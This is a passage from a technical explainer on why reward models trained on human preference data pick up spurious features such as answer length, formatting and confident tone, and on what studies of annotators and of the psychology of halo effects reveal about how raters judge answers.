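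Overlap can fail completely if raters with different aims ask different questions. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for example, one part contains mostly ordinary requests for help, labeled for helpfulness, while the other has a noticeably different mix of prompts, labeled for harmlessness. Raters with one aim did not judge prompts from the other part.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of the dataset to which other researchers had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations. This let them vary how often the rater's aim matched the type of prompt, from half the time (no relationship) to always (as in the original dataset). They trained three kinds of reward model on six such mixtures and had them predict, for example, which response a rater focused on helpfulness would prefer for a prompt from the harmlessness part.

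When aim and prompt type always matched, all three models did well on new examples of the familiar combinations. On the unfamiliar combinations, their accuracy fell to just below 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on these combinations rose as the training data included more examples of them.

The design of the reward model also mattered. The simplest model took the rater's aim as an extra input. A second model, which processed the text first and had a separate output for each aim, worked significantly better. A third added a penalty when the rater's aim was easy to predict from the model's internal representation of the text. This improved accuracy further, especially when aim and prompt type were strongly related, but it couldn't make up for the missing comparisons when aim and prompt type always matched.

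All three models were given each rater's aim, which in principle removes the confounding because we can analyse the two groups separately. The lack of overlap within each group remained a problem. Most real systems don't even have the rater's aim, since a user who types a question and clicks on an answer doesn't usually say what they were trying to achieve. The study's synthetic labels are a weakness because they stand in for judgments that no rater made.

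### Can reliance survive unlimited data?

In the cases so far, more data would help as long as there is some overlap. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that the problem can be worse. They study DPO with a simplified policy, in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. Core features determine how good the answer is. Spurious features don't, and the paper assumes that changing one of them alone never changes a rater's preference. DPO may still give these features some weight.

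To get an explicit solution, the team approximate the DPO loss near the start of training, when reward gaps are small. With one core feature and one spurious feature, the best weight for the spurious one, given unlimited data, is proportional to

v·m_s − k·m_c

Here m_s and m_c are the average differences between chosen and rejected answers in the spurious and the core feature, v is the average squared difference in the core feature, and k is the average product of the two differences. The formula contains two routes to reliance:

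- **Average difference.** If chosen answers have more of the spurious feature on average, m_s is not zero, and the feature gains weight even if it has nothing to do with the core feature.
- **Correlation with core features.** If differences in the two features go together, k is not zero, and the spurious feature can gain weight even if chosen and rejected answers have equal amounts of it on average. The paper calls this leakage.

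Moya and colleagues prove that if either quantity is non-zero, the spurious weight is "generically" non-zero too, meaning it vanishes only if the terms cancel exactly. Both quantities are properties of the population the data come from, so a larger sample doesn't remove them.

We can apply the formula to the 90-to-10 dataset, with raters who pick the correct answer 80% of the time whatever its length. If we code each difference as +1 or −1, then v = 1 and m_c = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The longer answer wins 74 times in 100, so m_s = 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. The longer answer is correct in 90 pairs and wrong in 10, so k = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The weight on length is proportional to 0.48 − 0.8 × 0.6, which is zero.

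This cancellation follows from assuming that raters respond only to correctness. Under that assumption, longer answers win more often only because they are more often correct, so the average difference in length is exactly what we would expect from the correlation. The theorem lets the averages and correlations vary independently, but they can't if raters ignore spurious features. The full logistic loss, without the approximation, is also lowest when the spurious weight is zero, provided that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy can represent every core feature, and the features don't always vary together.

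*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post by the paper's authors, goes too far in claiming that, under the paper's assumptions, reliance persists with unlimited data even if the labels perfectly match the quality of the answers. In our example, the weight on length would also be zero with perfect labels.

The two routes still matter in practice, partly because training may stop early. At the first step, the weights move in proportion to the average differences, so the weight on length grows by 0.48 for every 0.6 that the weight on correctness grows, and only further training removes the weight on length. In one of the team's simulations, where raters responded only to core features, the spurious weights rose above the level the formula predicts, then fell slowly, and were still above it after 15,000 steps.

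The other reason is that developers may try to fix the data by hand. Suppose the longer answer wins 740 of 1,000 comparisons like those above. To remove the average difference in length, a developer keeps all 260 comparisons that the shorter answer won and a random 260 of the 740 that the longer answer won. Longer and shorter answers now win equally often, but the correct answer wins 58% of the time when it is longer and 92% of the time when it is shorter. The best fit is a = 1.39 and b = −1.05, so the reward model penalises length even though the raters never cared about it.

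*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) makes the general point that cancelling the average difference does not remove leakage. The example also shows in which direction leakage shifts the weight on a spurious feature. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes leakage as spurious features inheriting the predictive signal of the core features they correlate with, which suggests a positive weight. In the formula, though, a positive correlation lowers the weight on the spurious feature unless the average difference offsets this.

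### When the model can't measure quality

A model can keep relying on spurious features no matter how much data it is trained on, if the core features are a poor guide to quality. Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on labels that depended only on a hidden quality score. Its accuracy on a test set with the spurious correlations reversed stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

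The paper presents this as support for its theorem, but the experiment's settings suggest a simpler explanation. Each of the ten core features equalled the quality score plus noise that varied as much as the score did. One of the spurious features tracked quality with much less noise. Relying on that feature was therefore the best way to predict the labels, however much data there was.

A reward model that can count words but can't check pharmacology is in a similar position. If longer answers are more often correct, length will help the model predict what knowledgeable raters choose, even if those raters ignore length completely, because the model leaves out correctness, which does affect their choices.

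Moya and colleagues also used DPO to train a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to choose between two hotels. The labels depended on features such as price, distance and star rating. In the training data, building age, lobby size and several other irrelevant details were almost perfectly correlated with hotel quality. After training, the model picked the better hotel 92% of the time on similar data, 74% when the irrelevant details were unrelated to quality, and 64% when the correlation was reversed. Every run used the same 5,000 ordinary pairs, so we can't tell whether more ordinary pairs would have helped.

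None of this does any harm while the old correlations hold. Moya and colleagues divide the loss in performance on new data into an estimation part, which shrinks as the training set grows, and a shift part, which doesn't. The shift part matters when the relationship between spurious features and quality changes. Optimisation itself tends to cause such a change, as in Gao and colleagues' example of answers that get longer without becoming more informative.

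### More data or different data?

A developer who sees a reward model rely on length therefore needs to know why before buying more labels.

| Cause | Would more data of the same kind help? | What else would help? |
|---|---|---|
| The features rarely come apart | Yes, but slowly | Collecting more discordant pairs |
| The features never come apart | No | Any comparisons that separate them |
| Raters' aims or tastes determine their prompts | No | Random assignment, or records of raters' aims plus overlap within each group |
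| The model can't measure quality, but a spurious feature tracks it | No | Pairs in which the feature doesn't track quality, or a more capable model |
| Raters really do respond to the feature | No, it would only measure their response more precisely | Better-informed raters, or a decision to discount the feature |

The second row is easy to overlook because even a large, varied dataset can lack the one comparison we need. For example, Moya and colleagues ran a simulation with only three kinds of comparison. One core feature had a true weight of 0.1, and the spurious feature changed only when that core feature did. The reward model gave the spurious feature some weight no matter how much data it was trained on. Our first 100 comparisons have the same problem, which doesn't depend on either of the two routes.

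Getting different data usually means intervening. In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) stresses that inferring the effects of interventions from observed associations requires either experiments or causal assumptions, and that neither more data nor a larger model can replace them. For preference data, he suggests assigning response templates at random, so that format varies independently of content, and using the templates as an *instrument*, a source of random variation that affects preferences only through the quality of the answer. The templates don't seem to meet that condition, since raters can see the format and may respond to it directly. But random templates would be a very good way to measure the effect of format itself.

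Kobalczyk and van der Schaar likewise want developers to vary chosen features systematically instead of collecting data passively. They also suggest asking users to explain their choices, or inferring users' aims from demographic information and past interactions. Explanations are easy to collect, but a rater swayed by a confident tone may not know it.

The last row of the table is the only one where better data about the same raters wouldn't solve the problem. A commenter on the blog post describes a case where the labels follow quick judgments of whether an answer looks good, which have a correlation of 0.8 with whether it is good. A reward model will then put nearly all its weight on looking good, since nothing predicts the labels better. Careful judgments might reach 0.95, and the commenter suggests using them to find answers of about equal quality that differ in how good they look at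 first glance. The authors agree that this would reduce the weight on first impressions, but say their method can't take a developer beyond the quality of the careful judgments.

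## What do studies of annotators show people responding to?

Researchers have used three methods to look for the features that influence raters. The simplest is to check which features are more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones. This shows what a reward model might learn from the labels, but not what influenced the raters. The second is regression, which can remove some misleading correlations by adjusting for other features, but only if someone has measured those features and they sometimes occur separately from the one being studied. The third is to run an experiment in which researchers change what raters see. A systematic difference in the ratings then comes from the change, although changing an answer's style often changes its content too.

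A feature can be very strongly associated with chosen answers even if it had no effect on raters. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found an example in the published code for LoRe, an earlier method for learning individual preferences. The code passed chosen answers to the model as ordinary text but rejected answers as a programming-language list, with brackets and quotation marks that no rater had seen. The model identified the chosen answer in held-out data about 98% of the time, but its accuracy fell to about 59% when the team formatted both answers the same way.

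### Features that predict choices

To search seven datasets, Movva and colleagues turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. They then train a small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using about four for each pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what sets the answers apart, such as the use of emojis. The researchers keep the description only if it also fits other pairs. Logistic regression then estimates how much each feature changes the win rate, adjusting for the difference in word count.

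These features capture about two thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing. But the team left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. So we can't learn from their results how much raters care whether an answer about two medicines is correct.

Two features predicted annotators' choices in dataset after dataset: direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting. In Community Alignment, win rates were 36 points higher for direct, on-topic answers and 48 points lower for answers written in paragraphs instead of bullets.

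Most other effects depended on the dataset. To compare datasets, the team had a language model judge which answer showed a feature more strongly in 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes went with a higher win rate on LMArena and on Reddit, where the "answers" are users' comments and the labels come from upvotes, but with a lower win rate in HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters favoured an informal tone, but it had the largest negative effect of the features compared in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values with participants from 75 countries. A critical stance went with a higher win rate on Reddit and a lower one in Community Alignment.

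Some of these differences may come from the answers rather than the raters. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction to start conversations about values. But PRISM used 21 models, so its answers often differ in tone or in whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, so its answers differ more in what they recommend.

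Movva and colleagues also found that giving their model the prompt as well as the answers did not consistently improve its predictions. They suggest that the answers often reveal what the user asked, as an answer about two medicines does. People's preferences could therefore depend heavily on the prompt even if a model predicts them well from the answers alone.

The team acknowledges that its features may not influence raters, but adds that models can learn from them anyway. One of its experiments supports the second point. A reward model trained on LMArena votes scored 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. The team then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model, which raised its safety score to 46.2% with no significant loss elsewhere. So those labels affect the reward model, whatever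 the voters' reasons were.

Another way to summarise a dataset is to ask a language model for the rules behind it. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a model propose principles that might explain individual choices, such as picking the more polite answer, and kept those that helped a model reconstruct the labels. They note that two quite different sets of principles could reconstruct the same labels equally well. This is the same problem as with the two causal stories.

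### Length and agreement with the user

Early studies of preference data drew attention to length and sycophancy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists several projects in which annotators tended to choose the longer answer. It also cites an analysis in which matching the user's beliefs was among the features that best predicted human preferences.

Later results are less uniform. Eldagla and colleagues found that word count alone predicted choices on 66,540 held-out pairs with 50.8% accuracy, barely above chance. A reward model can also learn a correlation with length that didn't come from raters. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of pairs. The correlation between length and reward was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 when half the labels were swapped, which leaves no information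 about anyone's preferences.

The sycophancy experiments described earlier, by Cheng and colleagues and by Bharadwaj and colleagues, had conflicting results, so it is too broad to say that raters like sycophancy.

### Confident answers and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked whether a single quality score reflects the errors that matter. They drew up ten kinds of error:

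- harmful or offensive content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting like a person, or offering to do things a chatbot can't do
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring instructions about format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- misrepresenting information in the request
- self-contradiction

One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts for these errors. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by four language models. Another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they thought important. The team then ran a Lasso regression, which shrinks the weights of weak predictors to zero, to see which errors lowered the scores.

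Six of the ten error types had weight in the regression. Refusals had the largest weight, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request had much smaller ones. The four with no weight were also the rarest, so we can learn little from the regression about how much raters mind them. The small weight on factual errors is also ambiguous, because raters may not have cared about the errors or may not have noticed them.

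As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues replaced one text in some pairs with something the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators correctly rated these *distractors* lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked them as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions. The instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request, and whether a text contradicts itself doesn't depend on the prompt. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression affected the other judgments, a possibility psychologists have long studied.

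Whether a response contradicts itself does not, by definition, depend on the prompt, yet people's ratings of self-contradiction changed with the prompt. This complicates any attempt to split preferences into prompt-free and prompt-dependent parts, because a developer who uses such ratings to measure self-contradiction will find an effect of the prompt that comes from the raters.

Next, the team varied the style of the texts. Before each prompt, they gave the model an instruction that annotators couldn't see, for example to sound uncertain or authoritative. A separate group of annotators confirmed that the tone had changed as intended. Since the instructions might also change how many errors a text contained, the team itself checked 300 of the 1,500 texts. The table leaves out refusals.

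| Hidden instruction | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors less than a quarter as often as the authors did in every style except the uncertain one, where they still reported them less often. They reported the fewest in the authoritative texts, even though the authors found about twice as many there as in the uncertain ones. Complex language made little difference to what crowdworkers reported.

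The two versions of a text differed in more than tone, so they were not counterfactual pairs. The uncertain texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, and the instruction to sound uncertain raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The authors' checks are also a limited standard, because they knew what the study was about and checked only about 60 texts in each style. The gap between 12.5% and 24.6% could be partly chance. But real errors could explain why crowdworkers found fewer of them in the authoritative texts only if there were a large gap in the opposite direction. It is more likely that a confident tone made people less suspicious.

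In the medicines example, then, tone can influence the choice by hiding the error. A rater who picks the long, confident answer may already care a great deal about accuracy. Asking that rater to give accuracy more weight wouldn't help, but pointing out the error might.

Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between scores for assertiveness and overall quality, but could not tell whether confident texts seemed better or better texts seemed more confident. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. The two models differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the training method.

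The team also collected overall scores from the annotators who had just checked for errors. Their scores were more closely related to the errors than scores from people without a checklist, so what raters respond to depends partly on what they were just asked to look for.

### Can experiments change style and nothing else?

Recent experiments have not fully separated style from content. Rewriting an existing answer, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, comes closest. Other studies have changed the behaviour of a whole system. In *Mind the Style* (2026), participants attempted a navigation task with help from either a friendly or a direct version of the same chatbot. People who used the friendly version were more satisfied, but they also completed the task more often, so some of their satisfaction may have come from succeeding. A control group with static written instructions and no chatbot did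 better at the task than either chatbot group, so the style people enjoy is evidently not always the most useful help.

Length is especially hard to isolate. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to judge answers to 30 realistic legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the answers after being told to make them excellent, good or intermediate in quality. The lawyers chose the answer intended to be better 66.9% of the time. But the answers intended to be better also tended to be longer, so the team regenerated the weaker answers in 300 comparisons to reverse which answer was longer, and had returning lawyers judge the new pairs.

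The team assumed that being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that all other differences have the same effect either way. If so, about 66% of the excellent answers' original advantage over chance is associated with length. Suppose an excellent answer originally won 67% of the time, 17 points above chance. About 11 of those points would be associated with length and 6 with everything else. After the reversal, the excellent answer would win about 45% of the time (50 + 6 − 11).

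The lawyers may have been responding to substance rather than word count, since a longer legal answer may cover more exceptions, and a regenerated answer can gain substance as well as words. Yang and colleagues warn that their estimate isn't necessarily a measure of bias. It is closer to the total effect of length than to its direct effect.

### Eight systems and three annotators

Length can affect ratings even when the answers are only a few symbols long. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, re-examined their own benchmark, in which eight language models summarised the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers each rated every model's emojis for 290 Bangla sentences on a five-point scale, giving 6,960 ratings.

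The models that used more emojis got higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between a model's average emoji count and its average rating. Each extra emoji went with a rating about 0.16 points higher, and only 0.34 points separated the best model from the worst. Sadab and Sakhawat then compared models using only the 2,599 cases in which two models had used the same number of emojis for the same sentence. Gemini 2.0 Flash moved from sixth place to first, and the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.12 with the old one.

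Neither analysis shows that emoji count caused the ratings. Several emojis may express a mixed emotion better than one, and the cases where two models use the same number may be unusual. But the original ranking is very weak evidence of emotional understanding.

The annotators also differed in how their ratings varied with the number of emojis. Each extra emoji went with a rating 0.33 points higher from one annotator and 0.09 points higher from another, while the third showed no significant relationship. Leaving out one annotator changed the winning model in two of the three cases. Claude 3 Haiku ranked first without one annotator's ratings and last without another's.

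Whether the models differ significantly depends on which question we ask. If we only want to know which models these three people preferred, 19 of the 28 pairs of models differ significantly. If we want to know what Bangla speakers in general would prefer, none of them do. More sentences would hardly help, as the formula for the reliability of the models' average ratings shows:

G = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × annotator)/R + σ²(model × sentence)/S + σ²(residual)/(R·S)]

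Here R is the number of annotators, S is the number of sentences, and each σ² is a variance. The term for annotators' disagreement about the models shrinks only as R grows. With three annotators, G was 0.34, and Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that they would need 27 annotators to reach the conventional threshold of 0.8. That calculation assumes that the wider population sees a difference between the models, which these ratings can't establish.

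### Looking for individual preferences

If annotators have stable tastes of their own, a model that knows who is rating should predict choices better. Eldagla and colleagues tested this with a method they call *Reward Basis Decomposition*. They write the reward that user u gives to answer y as

r(u, x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w + d(u))

where e(x, y) is an embedding of the prompt and answer, and V contains a small number of directions in the space of embeddings. The weights w are the same for everyone, and d(u) is the user's personal departure from them. Setting every d(u) to zero gives a model of what users have in common, so comparing the two versions shows what the personal part adds.

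On Community Alignment, removing the personal part changed accuracy on held-out choices by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Results were no better for the users who had rated the most pairs. Fitting personal weights for new users from five comparisons each lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points, because the weights picked up noise. On PRISM, a user's own direction predicted that user's choices no better than the direction of another user chosen at random.

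The method could have found nothing because it was a poor method, so the team also tested it on artificial users with known, conflicting tastes. A user's own direction outperformed another user's by about 40 points. The team also added an artificial disagreement to the PRISM data by dividing users into two groups with exactly opposite preferences, and the model's accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

These checks show that the method can find strong, cleanly opposed preferences, but not that it would find weak ones or ones the embeddings represent badly. Even among the artificial users, it matched only about half to the right set of tastes. Eldagla and colleagues say that their result concerns what their method can recover, and that individual preferences may still exist.

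A finding by Movva and colleagues in the same Community Alignment data supports that caution. Most annotators prefer lists, but some prefer paragraphs. Learning each annotator's preference on this one feature, from up to 16 of their conversations, improved predictions of their other choices by up to 1.1%, a small but statistically significant gain. The two teams used different embeddings and measures of success, and Movva and colleagues chose this feature because it varied far more than any other. Personal differences may be concentrated in a few features, which a general search through thousands of dimensions could easily miss.

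It is also hard to describe what the shared direction rewards. To find the direction for a concept such as confidence, Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write pairs of texts that differ in confidence, then took the average difference between their embeddings. They did this for six concepts with two models, using identical prompts, and compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

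The two models' directions for the same concept had an average similarity of only 0.67. The similarity was 0.95 for creativity but −0.25 for repetition, so the two "repetition" directions were somewhat opposed, although both sets of texts looked correct. Random error doesn't explain this, since directions from two halves of the same model's texts had similarities between 0.85 and 0.99. The shared direction's similarities to the concepts were much smaller, roughly 0.03 to 0.08. A claim that raters reward "fluency" based on such a small similarity may depend on which model wrote the examples of fluent text.

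### Noise, taste or different aims?

The evidence suggests that labels differ sometimes because raters choose inconsistently, sometimes because they like different things, and sometimes because they are trying to do different tasks.

Some labels carry little information about anyone's stable preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often respond without having an opinion, or make one up on the spot. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict reversed for 18.6% of prompts and average ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those annotators' ratings had only scattered randomly around everyone else's average, removing them should have left the averages about the same. Their ratings were evidently biased as well as inconsistent, and collecting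 more labels from similar people wouldn't remove that bias.

Wu's experiment with 50 participants is more dramatic but harder to interpret. Participants chose between two answers and then explained their choice on a new page, which sometimes showed the rejected answer as if they had chosen it. They did not notice 91% of 200 such swaps. One participant chose a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, even though it said that Lucifer is a planet.

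The experiment undermines the idea that we can learn what caused a choice just by asking for reasons afterwards. It doesn't prove that the original choices were random. Participants could no longer see both answers side by side, and people can forget an unfamiliar text even if they had a good reason to prefer it. Some of the explanations described the answer the participant had actually chosen.

Stated reasons still carry some information. Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote explanations of their choices, which Movva and colleagues did not use when extracting features. About 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature that distinguished the two answers, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the rest.

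Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, let people correct the reasons a model inferred for their choices. They point out that a student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably wanted small classes, not a name that comes earlier in the alphabet, but that a standard preference model cannot distinguish these reasons. After each choice, their system listed the preferences it had inferred, and participants could remove or change them. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, these edits improved predictions of participants' later choices. People may find it easier to recognise a wrong explanation of their choice than to explain it correctly themselves.

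Taste is the best explanation when the same people reliably differ over the same material, as with lists and paragraphs. The emoji ratings probably also reflect taste, since each annotator rated every item and their responses to emoji count differed so much. But with only three annotators, one may just have understood the task differently.

Some of the conflicts between datasets most likely arise because the people giving feedback had different aims. Someone trying out models on LMArena wants an answer, while many of the HH-RLHF annotators were trying to make an assistant less harmful, so it isn't surprising that the two groups vote differently on refusals. But they also saw different prompts and answers, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the conflict comes from their aims.

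Developers could use fairly simple experiments to tell whether raters disagree because of random noise, taste or different aims. Showing raters the same pair twice, some weeks apart, would measure how often they disagree with themselves. If they are consistent but differ from each other under the same instructions, the difference is probably one of taste. Giving randomly chosen raters different instructions for the same pairs would measure the effect of aims. The distinction matters because averaging over more raters reduces random noise, but it turns differences in taste into a compromise that may suit nobody. If raters have different aims, the average doesn't correspond to any of the instructions they were given.

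## What does research on halo effects say about separating a rater's judgements?

A developer who wants to know how much raters care about truthfulness, as opposed to clarity, could ask them to score the two separately. This works only if raters can judge one quality without being influenced by another. Hosking and colleagues' annotators apparently couldn't, since they reported more self-contradictions in texts that had nothing to do with the prompt. Psychologists call this a *halo effect*, in which an overall impression or one striking quality influences ratings of other qualities.

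### Aviation cadets and a Belgian instructor

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in a 1920 paper on ratings in the army. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early book on selecting staff, gives some of his figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the ratings of intelligence had a correlation of 0.58 with leadership, 0.51 with physique and 0.64 with character. Intelligence and physique probably aren't that closely related.

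Even so, correlations like these can't prove that one judgment influenced another. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) point out that people with pleasant personalities may really be better looking on average. They also describe a football player who likes hearty, brawny men and a drama student who likes witty, lean ones. If brawny men tend to be hearty and lean men tend to be witty, both raters will give correlated scores for likability and looks, even though neither judgment affects the other.

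Nisbett and Wilson showed 118 students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a fairly strong accent. In one version he was warm, enthusiastic and respectful of students. In the other he was cold and distrustful, and explained that he set weekly quizzes because students couldn't be trusted to do the reading. Each student saw one version, then rated how much they would like him as a teacher and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

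Average liking was 5.48 on an eight-point scale for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the first group liked his accent, but very few of the second group did.

To check whether the instructor had simply smiled more when he was being warm, Nisbett and Wilson showed both versions to 34 other students with the sound off. These students rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in each. The silent videos couldn't test the accent, so the finding about his accent depends on his having spoken with the same one both times.

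The experiment is important because the students had no need to guess. If we like someone, we may assume that they have other good qualities we haven't observed. But these students could see what the instructor looked like, and their impression of him still affected their ratings of his looks.

### When raters get the reasons backwards

Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of the students whether their liking for the instructor had influenced their other ratings. Most denied it, and many kept denying it when the researchers pressed them afterwards. One woman insisted that she had judged his appearance before he began to speak.

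The team asked another 56 students the opposite question, whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Students who had seen the cold version tended to say that all three had made them like him less. But the experiment had changed his manner, so mostly it was how much they liked him that had affected their view of these traits. Nisbett and Wilson accept that these students could have been partly right if everyone found his looks and accent unattractive. In that case, though, the students who saw the warm version were wrong, because on average they reported no such effect.

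This problem differs from the one in Wu's experiment, where people defended answers they hadn't chosen. Nisbett and Wilson's students named features that did accompany their dislike, but they reversed the direction of influence. A rater who rejects an answer about two medicines as "unclear" might be doing the same. The answer may have been hard to follow, or its curt tone may have annoyed the rater, who then found it unclear. In that second case, a developer who rewards clarity will leave the curt tone in place.

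Movva and colleagues found that many written explanations match a feature of the answers, but this can't show that those features influenced the choice. Such explanations can still suggest which features to vary in an experiment.

### Three ways to produce a halo

Two ratings can be correlated because the qualities really go together, which psychologists call *true halo*, or because of how the rater judges them, which they call *illusory halo*. An observed correlation usually reflects both. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) describes three sources of illusory halo that Fisicaro and Lance distinguished in 1990. Each should produce a different pattern of correlations, for example on a form that asks for separate scores for helpfulness, truthfulness and clarity.

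| Causal model | What the rater does | Which scores rise and fall together | When the extra correlation should disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| General impression | Likes the answer as a whole and raises every score | All three | Among answers that the rater likes equally overall |
| Salient dimension | Notices one quality, such as a clear layout, and lets it affect the other scores | Truthfulness and helpfulness both follow clarity | Among answers that seem equally clear |
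| Inadequate discrimination | Doesn't distinguish two of the qualities, such as helpfulness and truthfulness | Mainly the two that the rater confuses | When the rater learns the difference |

The first two models are hard to tell apart if one striking quality largely determines the overall impression. Still, Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro (1994), in *Tests of three causal models of halo rater error*, found that the general impression model explained the errors best. Lance, LaPointe and Stewart (1994), in *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal-Models*, then tried to create conditions that would favour the other two models, but still found the effect of the general impression. They concluded that halo error is a single phenomenon, which researchers should define as the influence of a general impression on specific ratings.

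A form for rating AI answers could still produce the third pattern, because its categories overlap in meaning. For example, dangerous advice about medicines isn't helpful. A rater who lowers the helpfulness score because of a factual error may be applying the definition of helpfulness correctly, and the resulting correlation would be true halo.

### How a halo can look negative

Researchers traditionally measure illusory halo by subtracting the true correlation between two qualities from the correlation between the ratings of those qualities. They can estimate the true correlation from expert ratings, for example. But random errors in the ratings can make the result badly misleading.

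Suppose clarity and truthfulness each have a variance of 1 and a true correlation of ρ. A rater's score for each quality is the true value, plus 0.5 times a general impression, plus a random error. The general impression also has a variance of 1 and, to keep things simple, has nothing to do with either quality. If the random errors are independent and have variance v, the correlation between the two scores is

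(ρ + 0.25) / (1.25 + v)

The general impression adds 0.25 to the top because both scores share it. If ρ is 0.6 and there is no random error, the observed correlation is 0.68, so the usual measure correctly gives a positive halo of 0.08. Now let the random error have a variance of 1:

| True correlation | Observed, random error only | Observed, random error and halo | Usual measure of halo |
|---|---|---|---|
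| 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.11 | +0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.38 | −0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.51 | −0.39 |

The general impression has the same influence on the scores in every row, and it always raises their correlation. But the usual measure shows a positive halo in the first row, none in the second and a negative halo in the other two. This is because random error pulls the observed correlation towards zero, which lowers the measure even though the halo hasn't changed. Comparing the third column with the second would give the right sign, but that requires knowing how much random error the ratings contain.

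In *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings*, Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe (1990) proposed that several studies had found negative halo because positive halo combined with inaccurate ratings can look negative. Their reanalysis of data from two of those studies supported this explanation. They suggested that positive halo might be more widespread than researchers had recently thought.

One of those datasets came from *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (Murphy and Reynolds, 1988). Participants watched sets of videotapes in which the true correlations between qualities varied widely, then rated them either immediately or after a delay. The true correlations had only a small effect on the correlations between ratings, which differed reliably only when the differences in true correlation were extreme. Participants overestimated the true correlation only when it was small.

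Our table has the same pattern. Raising the true correlation from 0 to 0.9 raises the observed correlation by only 0.40, and the observed correlation exceeds the true one only in the first row. We assumed in the table that the general impression has the same influence whatever the true correlation, which fits later evidence. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, found no relationship between that influence and the true correlation, and concluded that raters draw independently on what they remember observing and on their general impression.

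### The case for a moratorium

In a 1993 review, *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, Murphy, Jako and Anhalt examined the standard view that halo is common, that it is a rater's error with true and illusory components, that it inflates correlations because a general evaluation influences specific judgments, and that it does harm. They found every part of this view wrong or problematic. They called for a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research, because these indices mix true and illusory halo and because the consequences of halo errors are often unclear.

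Lance and colleagues were more confident that halo is real and widespread, but their explanation of negative halo is also a good reason to distrust the usual index. The case for the moratorium therefore does not depend on halo being rare. The measurement problem has persisted. *Beyond reliability*, a study of how well raters assess behaviour in simulations, notes that there is no standard way to calculate the halo effect and uses the spread of a rater's scores within a performance instead.

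That measure has the same weakness. If a rater gives an answer 6 for helpfulness, 6 for truthfulness and 6 for clarity, the lack of spread could mean the rater didn't distinguish the qualities or that the answer was equally good in all three respects.

### Can a statistical model find the halo raters?

Jin and Chiu (2022), in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects*, try to separate true from illusory halo using ordinary rating data. In their model, some criteria are harder to score well on than others. A normal rater's scores reflect these differences, whereas a halo rater applies one general standard to every criterion.

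In the model, the log odds that rater j gives student n a mark of k instead of k − 1 on criterion i are

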